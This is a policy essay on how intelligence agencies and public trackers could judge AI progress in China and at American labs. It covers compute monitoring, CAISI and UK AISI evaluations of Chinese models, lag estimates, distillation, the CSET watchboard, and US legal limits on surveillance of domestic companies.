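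Distributed training makes it harder to find a large AI project by looking for a large data center. Developers have usually trained a model in one data center or a few, because the chips exchange results constantly. Newer methods let groups of chips exchange updates less often, so the groups can be far apart. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that this opens a gap in monitoring that existing technical measures cannot close. He thinks governments could close it by combining chip registries with whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Spreading out a project also requires more technicians, electricians and landlords, any of whom might talk about it.

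In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) judge that governments can probably see much of each other's AI projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. One reason is that developers now use more computing in the later stages of training, when the model practices tasks. This mostly involves running the model, so from outside it can look much like serving customers. An analyst who looked only for the steady pattern of early training might miss the stage in which the model gained its most worrying abilities.

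Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer, or run many copies of it on a research problem. Even a data center that has never trained a model could therefore be important. For these uses, the total number of chips a developer controls would help analysts judge how much work its AI could do, even if they could not tell when the AI became capable of that work.

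## How could analysts judge what a foreign AI system can do?

Analysts can judge a foreign AI system most reliably by running it and giving it tasks. They can do this with many leading Chinese models, because the developers publish the parameters. If a developer keeps a system private, analysts have to infer its abilities from papers, from how people use the developer's products, or from secret sources.

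### Ways to make an estimate

Open-weight models are the easiest to test. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Beijing company's model and ran it on servers CAISI controlled. Z.ai therefore could not see the questions or interfere with the answers, which a developer can do when its model runs only on its own servers.

Technical papers often give a model's size, the amount of training data and the number of chip hours, which lets analysts check whether the developer's account is consistent. Published test scores are weaker evidence, because developers choose which ones to report.

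Deployment can show whether a system is useful outside a test. Download counts measure popularity more than ability. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own. Military purchases are more informative. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, reports that the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But a purchase mostly shows what the buyer hopes a system can do, and analysts would still need to find out whether the swarms work.

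To judge an unreleased system, an agency would need a source inside the company, intercepted messages or a stolen copy. Internal test results would be much more useful than an employee's remark that the next model is astonishing, especially if they came with the questions and settings used. Secret collection may become more important, since Anthropic believes that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private.

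### Why a test sets a floor

A test shows what a model did under one set of conditions. Somebody else may get better results from the same model with better instructions, better tools or more computing power, so the score is a lower bound on its ability. In CAISI's mathematics tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without the instructions that Z.ai recommends. Britain's AI Security Institute acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to get the best performance from each one.

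An average result can also understate what a persistent user could achieve. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and a real company might notice the failed attempts.

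More training can also raise the minimum capability analysts should assume. According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same design as GLM-5.2 but received more late-stage training. Z.ai released it two months after GLM-5.2. A government with enough chips and skilled staff could secretly improve a published model in the same way.

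Tests can also overstate ability. If the questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model may have learned the answers without learning to solve the problems. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability only for tasks like those in the test, and only if the model had not seen the questions before.

### CAISI's findings on Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. CAISI published its first evaluation that September. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The American models did better in nearly every category and solved over 20 percent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks.

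In December, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi solved 56 percent of a set of real software problems, and DeepSeek solved 55 percent. On one security benchmark, both scored 40 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74 percent.

The most detailed public account of the center's method comes from its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) used a technique from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

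pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. On CAISI's ability scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

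CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some that CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, which makes it less likely that it picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad.

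GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, came closer. CAISI found it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar on cybersecurity to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. The scores below, in percent, show how much the comparison depends on the test.

| Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning browser flaws into working attacks | 21 | Not tested | 41 | 57 |
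| Difficult security puzzles | 39 | 32 (partly estimated) | 71 | 66 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 42 | 44 | 78 | 80 |
| Fixing real software problems (public test) | 75 | 74 | 81 | 90 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 90 | 96 | 93 |
| High school mathematics contest | 96 | 96 | 96 | 98 |

The mathematics contest no longer separates the models, while the private programming test puts both Chinese models far behind.

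Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July. UK AISI and CAISI tested only its cybersecurity skills, partly because of how the model was hosted. It did better than GLM-5.2 at developing attacks from known browser flaws. But it did not achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 flaws tested. The strongest models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete cyberattack tools without human help, an ability Anthropic first announced in its own Mythos Preview that April. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

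CAISI belongs to a department with a political interest in the results. MeriTalk quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describing the first evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and crediting the president for it. Outsiders also cannot check the private tests, and the eight-month figure depends on CAISI giving five subject areas equal weight. Still, UK AISI ran its own tests and also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks, so politics probably does not explain that result.

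### How many months behind?

Most recent estimates put the best released Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives one of the later estimates, for GLM-5.3. The estimates in the table do not all measure the same thing.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models overall, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
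| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models overall, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro overall, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 overall, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote that Chinese AI models could lag by up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

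The estimated lag also depends on how analysts measure it, because developers release models at irregular intervals. Suppose American models scored 140 in December and 150 in February, and a Chinese model scores 145 in June. The lag is six months measured against the December model, four against the February model, and five against a line drawn between the two. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trends to both countries' models, which is sensible but gives a less certain answer when there are few models to fit.

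Press reports often give the gap as a percentage instead, which makes it sound much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index in April. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6 percent for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. Scores bunch together once a test becomes easy, as the mathematics contest shows, so a model whose score is 3 percent lower can be half a year behind.

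All these figures compare released models. They would mislead an analyst if one country's developers held their best systems back for longer than the other's.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems at length before answering. It roughly matched o1, a model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. On January 27, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI developers would need so many chips.

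Anybody following DeepSeek could have anticipated R1. In May 2024, the company released a model so cheap that it set off a price war in China, along with a paper on the methods that made it cheap. In November, it put a preview of R1 on its website. In late December, it published DeepSeek-V3, the model it built R1 on, with a detailed technical report.

That report was the source of the famous $5.6 million figure, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying the 2.788 million hours of chip time it had used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version made for China that American export controls allowed until October 2023.

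Analysts could check this claim with simple arithmetic. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip hours for this stage, so each chip would have averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That rate is quite plausible, since it is about a third of the chip's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

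But the figure covered only V3's final training. DeepSeek stated in its report that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the additional training that produced R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. Comparing $5.6 million with an American company's whole budget therefore made no sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the time that one of his company's leading models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that comparison, DeepSeek's training was several times cheaper, rather than a hundred times.

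R1 undercut officials' confidence in China's chip shortage and showed that a competitor could reproduce OpenAI's new kind of reasoning model within months. It did not show that chips no longer mattered, although many commentators drew that conclusion.

The surprise was therefore mainly a failure of attention and partly one of analysis. Collection was the smallest problem, though secret sources might have helped establish how many chips DeepSeek had. Some intelligence agencies may have expected it, since what they told officials beforehand is not public.

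### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which it had generated with R1.

American companies object when competitors distill their models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier partly through "large-scale distillation attacks". The company has a commercial interest in stopping these attacks and uses the allegation to argue for tighter controls. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers suggest that Z.ai may have distilled GLM-5.2 from American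 models, but nobody has proved it.

Copying can make a follower look like an innovator because a test score does not show how a model got its ability. The original developer has to pay for failed experiments while discovering what works, but the follower can reach a similar score quickly and cheaply. An analyst who compared only scores and costs would conclude that the follower had better methods.

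Analysts can look for signs of copying rather than innovation by testing a model on new tasks, unlike those a copier would probably have collected answers for. A copied model may do worse on these. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks, but weak results could also come from too little computing power or different priorities. Better evidence of innovation would be a published method that other developers test and adopt, or a developer that keeps improving its models after losing access to the stronger model.

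Whether a model is copied or original matters more for some warnings than for others. A copied model that can break into networks is as dangerous as an original one. But a developer that depends on copying will find it hard to reach AGI first, because it needs somebody else's stronger model to copy.

### Which abilities matter most

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) argues that the United States should judge Chinese AI systems by what they can do rather than by how far behind they are. He writes that focusing on rankings breeds complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. He groups the dangers into three areas: military operations, cyberattacks and biological weapons; censorship, surveillance, influence campaigns and espionage; and industrial dominance and foreign dependence on Chinese technology.

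Remler's case is strongest on cyberattacks, where tests can show whether a model has crossed a given threshold. The military and biological evidence is less direct. According to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), he infers from programming scores that leading Chinese models could support intelligence analysis and operational planning, though energy use and delays limit their deployment. He also reports that R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6 percent, but answering questions about viruses is very different from making one in a laboratory. Foreign dependence on Chinese models seems to be a different kind of problem, since even a mediocre model could create it if it were cheap.

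Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. CAISI took about three weeks to complete its assessment of GLM-5.2. CAISI and UK AISI published results for Kimi K3 within a week, but covered only cybersecurity. An assessment completed in three days would probably be useful as a first alert but a poor estimate of the model's full ability.

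For warning of AGI, the most important ability is speeding up AI research, because it could make today's lag a poor guide to the future one. Suppose a follower is eight months behind the leader. If AI doubled only the follower's pace of progress, the follower would catch up in eight months. If AI doubled only the leader's pace, the follower would be 20 months of ordinary progress behind after a year.

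Analysts could test whether an open-weight model can do original research by asking it to design and run experiments on problems whose solutions nobody has published. For a private system, they would have to look for effects on its developer, which might devote more of its computing to internal research without hiring more researchers, make large improvements at shorter intervals, or need much less computing than usual for each improvement. Extra chips or one good human idea could cause some of the same changes, so evidence from inside the company, such as records showing which experiments AI had chosen and run without human direction, would be especially valuable.

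## What can public trackers show, and what would secret collection add?

Public trackers can identify many of the people working on advanced AI, estimate their computing power and compare the models they release. They reveal much less about unreleased models, private test results and government plans, where secret collection could help most.

### A prototype for watching China

*China's Advanced AI Research*, by Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a prototype "watchboard". The system would search public sources for signs of progress toward broadly capable AI in China and alert analysts. The immediate aim was to learn who in China was taking which steps, rather than to measure how close anyone was to building such AI.

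They began with a list of institutions, chosen mainly for their published research and stated goals. The list has ten entries for each of three approaches: large-scale machine learning, research that imitates the brain, and interfaces between brains and computers. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences appears twice.

Next they added people, including Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at the brain-research institutes and researchers who had published relevant journal papers. A database linked these people and institutions by location, joint papers and citations. An analyst could use it to notice, for example, that a provincial laboratory often published with Tencent.

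The team then wrote two lists of indicators. One covered general activity, such as new buildings, larger budgets, suspicious purchases and the "disappearance" of important researchers or lines of research. The other covered research topics to watch, such as how to control an advanced AI. The team used these lists to develop search terms in Chinese and English, and planned to keep 100 to 200 of them.

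Software would periodically search a large database of scholarly papers, as well as websites and news, for the terms. It would remove duplicates and alert human analysts, who would decide what mattered. Parts of this system were still under construction when the team published its report.

Human review matters because many of the search terms are crude. "Parameter", for example, appears in papers from every branch of engineering. If the terms produced 2,000 new results a week and each took three minutes to check, the work would take 100 hours a week, or two and a half people working full time.

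The terms also need checking. The list includes "relative strength index", a stock-market measure, probably because it shares the abbreviation RSI with recursive self-improvement. It also translates "architecture search", a method of designing neural networks, using the Chinese word for the architecture of buildings. Hannas and colleagues called the list a first attempt, but these mistakes show that such a team needs people who know AI as well as Chinese.

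### Xiamen and Wuhan

The team's example of a success is Xiamen University, where the researcher Hugo de Garis ran an "artificial brain" project from 2008 to 2011. A 2017 survey of the world's AGI projects dropped it, but when Hannas and colleagues searched again in 2021, they found a revived AI institute with an unusually large number of permanent or potentially permanent posts. Its researchers had kept publishing on AGI after de Garis's project ended. People at the university had also written 93 papers with Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu, 16 with the Institute of Automation and 11 with Alibaba.

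This was a modest success. The joint papers show that people collaborated, but not that they worked on AGI. The team found no major AGI program at Xiamen, though it argued that the university was clearly moving back toward such research.

The failure was in Wuhan, a city in central China. In mid-2021, the team ranked Chinese organizations by how many AI papers they had published in Chinese journals. Three of the top 20 were in Wuhan.

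| Wuhan organization | 2015 rank and papers | 2020 rank and papers |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan University School of Information Management | 1st, 1,037 | 2nd, 1,249 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 42nd, 345 | 17th, 632 |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology | 25th, 459 | 20th, 595 |

The School of Information Management had already ranked first in 2015, so the team could have noticed it years earlier. But the school is known for library and information science, and many of its papers may have applied AI to managing documents rather than improved AI itself, a difference that a count of papers cannot show.

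The team had also seen a stronger clue and set it aside. In 2020 it compiled Chinese government grants for research combining AI and brain science, which averaged about $118,000 in 2018. It left two grants to scientists in Wuhan, worth $10.2 million and $2.8 million, out of the totals because they were so large. Leaving out extreme values makes sense when calculating a typical grant, but a warning analyst should investigate them.

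In May 2021, the team missed the opening of an AI computing center in Wuhan. That month, Huawei, the Institute of Automation and a local development zone announced plans for a "general artificial intelligence platform" there. Public information about Wuhan was plentiful, but the team had no routine for checking it.

In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) call the city an alternative springboard to AGI. The Washington Times (2025) reported that they described a plan to develop AI through interactive learning and spread it through the city's industry and commerce. But China's leading models have come mostly from companies in Beijing and Hangzhou, so overlooking Wuhan has probably done little harm so far.

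### Was the design too broad?

Two-thirds of the entries on the institution list concerned brain-inspired AI or brain-computer interfaces. This was a reasonable precaution in 2022, before large models had pulled so far ahead of the alternatives. However, the published search terms include "cyborg" and "brain transplant" but not "large language model" or "transformer", the design used in most leading language models. An analyst relying on those terms could have missed many of the most important papers.

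The list of institutions would have done somewhat better, since it included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. It could not have included DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. It also did not include Z.ai, but it listed one of that company's co-founders, Tang Jie, as a leader of a Beijing research academy. Following important researchers as they start companies could therefore have helped fill such gaps.

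The CSET team still studies approaches to AGI other than large models. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines efforts to reach AGI by putting AI into robots and drones. Checking such alternatives a few times a year would probably be enough for a small warning team.

### What public trackers measure now

Several organizations now follow parts of AI progress in far more detail than the watchboard did. Epoch AI keeps a database of models with estimates of the computing used to train them, and also studies chips and data centers. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success to the time people needed. A result of three hours at 80 percent reliability means the model should complete about four in five tasks that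 take a person three hours, however long the model itself takes.

Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs the same tests on released models, combines the scores into an index, and compares the models' prices and speeds. CSET analysts study purchasing notices from the Chinese military. CSET's *Peer Watch* research also examines budgets, investment, patents and the recruitment of scientists.

| Tracker | What it can help establish | What it can miss |
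|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Who has enough computing for a large project | What the computers are doing |
| METR | How large a task a model can complete without help | Abilities outside the tasks it tests |
| Artificial Analysis | How released models compare | Models that developers keep private |
| CSET procurement research | What the Chinese military wants to buy | Secret contracts, and whether the products work |

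These measures are more useful together. Suppose Epoch AI found that a company had tripled its computing power, but the company released no better model for a year. It might have a secret model, or it might have failed to train one or used the chips to serve customers. Public information would show that the company was worth investigating, and an intelligence agency could then look for evidence of which explanation was right.

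Public databases can also miss AI companies. In a 2021 project with the firm Amplyfi, CSET used machine learning to find Chinese AI companies through their websites and other Chinese-language pages. Two high-quality commercial databases did not label or describe most of those companies as AI-related. An analyst who relied on the databases alone would have underestimated the number of Chinese AI companies.

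### What only secret sources might reveal

Secret collection could give an agency test results for unreleased models, the location of a disguised data center, or records of what officials plan to do with a system. It could also reveal doubts inside a company, for example if engineers report that training has failed twice while the company tells investors that its next model is nearly ready. Learning of such failures could be as valuable as discovering a hidden success, because it could prevent a needless race.

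Journalists sometimes obtain similar information without spying. In July 2026, Reuters cited three people familiar with the talks in reporting that Chinese officials had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including unreleased ones (carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Reuters could not learn how the limits would work or whether they would take effect. A well-placed secret source might have known which options senior officials favored, though the officials may not have decided yet.

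The satellites and interception systems used for secret collection are expensive, and an agency may need years to recruit someone with access to an AI laboratory. By then, the models that person knows about may be obsolete. Secret sources can also lie, as Curveball did about Iraq, or misunderstand what they see.

Protecting a source restricts how officials can use its information. If the United States publicly described an unreleased Chinese model, its developer could look for whoever had revealed it. *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Special Competitive Studies Project, explains that agencies deliberately make it hard to release secret material to foreign partners. Legal limits and the need to protect sources also hinder sharing with American companies and universities. These restrictions could keep a stolen technical document about AI from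 the outside researchers best able to judge it.

Usher and colleagues recommend that analysts write assessments for wider release from the start and separate out the few details that must remain secret. This would work well for a judgment based mostly on public papers and satellite pictures, but less well for one that depends on a single intercepted conversation, because removing that detail would remove the reason to believe the judgment.

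### China's technical intelligence network

China has had a national network for collecting public information on foreign science and technology since 1958. The network contributed to China's development of nuclear weapons. CSET estimates that it has about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives, who serve organizations at many levels of government. According to CSET, Chinese officials turn to open sources first, whereas American agencies mostly use them to support secret reporting.

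Language may be part of the reason. The Chinese word *qingbao* means both information and intelligence, so Chinese officials do not naturally rank published material below intelligence. China is also developing an AI-based intelligence platform called Supermind.

The size of this workforce is a poor guide to how many people the United States needs. Much of the Chinese network's work is finding foreign technology that Chinese organizations can use, while an American warning team would mainly need to notice important changes. CSET argues that the two jobs are more alike than they look, because Americans must know what China acquires abroad in order to judge what it can do. That is a good reason to track technology transfers, but tracking them doesn't require anything close to 100,000 people.

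### Access to Chinese information

The watchboard depended heavily on China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database estimated to hold more than 90 percent of the scholarly work published in China. In April 2023, CNKI cut foreign universities off from some of its collections, including dissertations, conference papers and official statistics, as Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) reported. Foreign users also lost access to the company database Qichacha and the financial data service Wind in 2022 and 2023.

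According to CSET's *U.S. Think-Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data*, the Wall Street Journal attributed Beijing's restrictions on Chinese data partly to alarming reports by American think tanks, including CSET. Public sources can therefore need protection too. Analysts who publish a finding and the exact database behind it may help Chinese officials decide what to close, much as India may have learned from the American protest in 1995 what satellites could see.

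But the University of California had regained its suspended access to dissertations, statistical yearbooks and census data by April 2024, according to CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), a notice from the university's digital library. The university had kept access to most Chinese academic journals throughout. CNKI had separately removed some articles to check their copyright.

Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through connections in 14 countries. More than half were inaccessible from abroad, but only about 10 percent deliberately blocked foreign visitors. Most of the other failures seemed to come from slow connections and poorly coordinated networks. An analyst who treated every inaccessible site as evidence of secrecy would greatly overestimate how much China was hiding.

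The deliberate blocking still matters. Brussee cites a 2018 analysis on the website of China's state secrets administration that warned about foreign organizations combining large amounts of public data. In 2022, the government told its departments to prevent such combinations from exposing state secrets. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, published by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, also identifies geopolitical tension as a main cause of disappearing data.

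These restrictions would probably hurt public trackers more than intelligence agencies. Websites usually block foreigners by checking where they connect from, and an agency could connect through a computer in China. A university or think tank may not be able to do this legally or safely. Some information that anyone could once read might therefore become available only through secret collection.

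Access to AI models could also narrow. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and computing clusters. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the controls would cover transfers of the underlying technology, including putting a model on foreign servers, but would exempt foreign use through websites, apps and other online services.

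CAISI could therefore still query a Chinese model online. But to run the model on its own servers, as it did with GLM-5.2, CAISI would need the kind of transfer that China wants to control.

So far, the proposal has not ended open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process that month for publishing models and licensing them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to Chinese state television that promised companies could continue their commercial work "as usual". Analysts should watch whether China later approves ordinary models but holds back the strongest ones, a kind of system that Chinese legal experts discussed at a meeting in May.

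### Should the United States create an open-source body?

CSET wants a National S&T Analysis Center within the US government to track foreign science and technology. Usher and colleagues favor a new open-source organization that would cover all intelligence subjects. Because creating one could take years, they suggest starting with a nonprofit that would select and buy data and software from private companies for intelligence agencies. They think the government could establish the nonprofit within a year if Congress funded it.

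They mainly argue that secret work overwhelms the agencies' existing open-source staff. Most of these staff need security clearances and spend much of their time on classified priorities. Security rules limit the software they can use, and buying a new tool can take many months. The agencies also employ many times more imagery analysts than open-source analysts.

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep some open-source work in-house. An analyst who sees both public and secret evidence may notice that a published paper explains an intercepted message. Officials could also ask that analyst to check a sensitive lead without revealing it to an outside organization. Usher and colleagues acknowledge that existing teams have done remarkable work by combining the two kinds of evidence. Some senior officials would rather improve these teams than create a separate body.

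However, secrecy lowers the quality of the work because fewer people can check it. CSET published the watchboard's search terms, so anyone who reads Chinese and knows AI can find the mistakes in them. If the list were classified, the same mistakes could go uncorrected for years. An open organization could publish its methods and most of its findings so that others could correct them, while keeping a few vulnerable sources private.

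Hannas and colleagues proposed expanding their watchboard with a team of 11, including linguists, analysts, a software engineer and a database manager. If each person cost $250,000, the team would cost $2.75 million a year, before data and computing. Even at several times that price, the team would be a cheap way to find out what an agency can learn without spying.

Such a team could point the agencies to companies whose public behavior had changed, but it could not replace secret collection. The agencies would still need to find out what those companies were working on, how their models performed in private tests, and whether the people building them believed the results.

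## Can intelligence agencies follow progress at American AI companies?

US intelligence agencies can only partly follow progress at American AI companies. They are allowed to read what the companies publish and accept information the companies offer, but not to spy on a company because it seems close to AGI. The best released Chinese models are several months behind the best American ones, so if AGI arrives soon, an American laboratory will probably build it first. The limits on watching American companies therefore leave a large gap in any warning system.

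### What the law allows

The National Security Act of 1947, which created the CIA, bars the agency from having police, subpoena or law-enforcement powers or any internal security role. CIA officers can ask an American company for information, but the company can refuse.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, sets general rules for all the agencies. It defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organizations and people. It also treats a corporation formed in the United States as a "United States person", unless a foreign government directs and controls it, so OpenAI and Anthropic have much the same protection as a citizen. Agencies may keep public information about such companies, and information the companies give them willingly, under procedures the attorney general approves. But agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence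 inside the country to learn about "the domestic activities of United States persons".

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 covers wiretaps and similar surveillance inside the United States. The government must ordinarily show a special court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Training an advanced model does not make an American company either of these. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, authorized surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants but prohibited using it to target Americans.

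The agencies might still learn about American laboratories by accident. If the NSA intercepted a message in which a Chinese spy described an unreleased OpenAI model, analysts could keep it as foreign intelligence. They would normally have to leave the company's name out of their reports unless readers needed it to understand the message. But a warning system can hardly rely on such intercepts, because they depend on foreign spies learning of the progress first.

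The FBI investigates crimes and foreign espionage inside the United States. It can look into the theft of a model, question an employee suspected of working for China, or warn a company about hackers. Rapid technical progress is neither a crime nor a sign of espionage, so it gives the FBI no reason to investigate a company.

Many of these limits date from the 1970s, when journalists and a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed serious abuses. The CIA had opened files on about 7,200 Americans while looking for foreign influence on the antiwar movement. The FBI had spied on Martin Luther King Jr. and tried to discredit him. For 30 years, three telegraph companies had given the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams without warrants, in a program called SHAMROCK.

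SHAMROCK is the most relevant precedent for AI because the companies cooperated voluntarily. Their consent did not protect the people whose messages they carried. AI companies hold millions of people's private conversations, so an arrangement that satisfied both the company and the government could still harm the company's customers.

### What companies already disclose

The simplest legal source is what companies choose to publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a similar published figure to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which outsiders cannot check. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

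Securities filings carry more weight because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anyone could read this warning, but Anthropic had both written the threshold and decided when it was met.

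Companies can also let the government test models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to do this with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. These tests give officials some notice, but the company decides when to hand the model over, and it may already have used the model internally for months.

Reporting laws could remove some of that discretion. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would have been just above that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from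 models they use internally. This information is closer to what a warning analyst needs, but a company can make a great deal of progress without a safety incident.

SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. These employees could tell officials that their company had hidden a result. However, most employees see only part of a company's work, and many own shares that would lose value if regulators intervened.

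### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on safety controls, audits and board oversight. The agreement's title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted several, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The companies have not agreed on a deadline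 for the auditors to finish.

Unusually, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the accord's task force. This gives the head of the intelligence community a way to talk to the companies, but it gives the agencies no new power to inspect them. In the December commitments, the companies did not promise to tell the government how capable their unreleased models are. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own safety rules without measuring how fast its models are improving. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

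### METR's assessment of Anthropic

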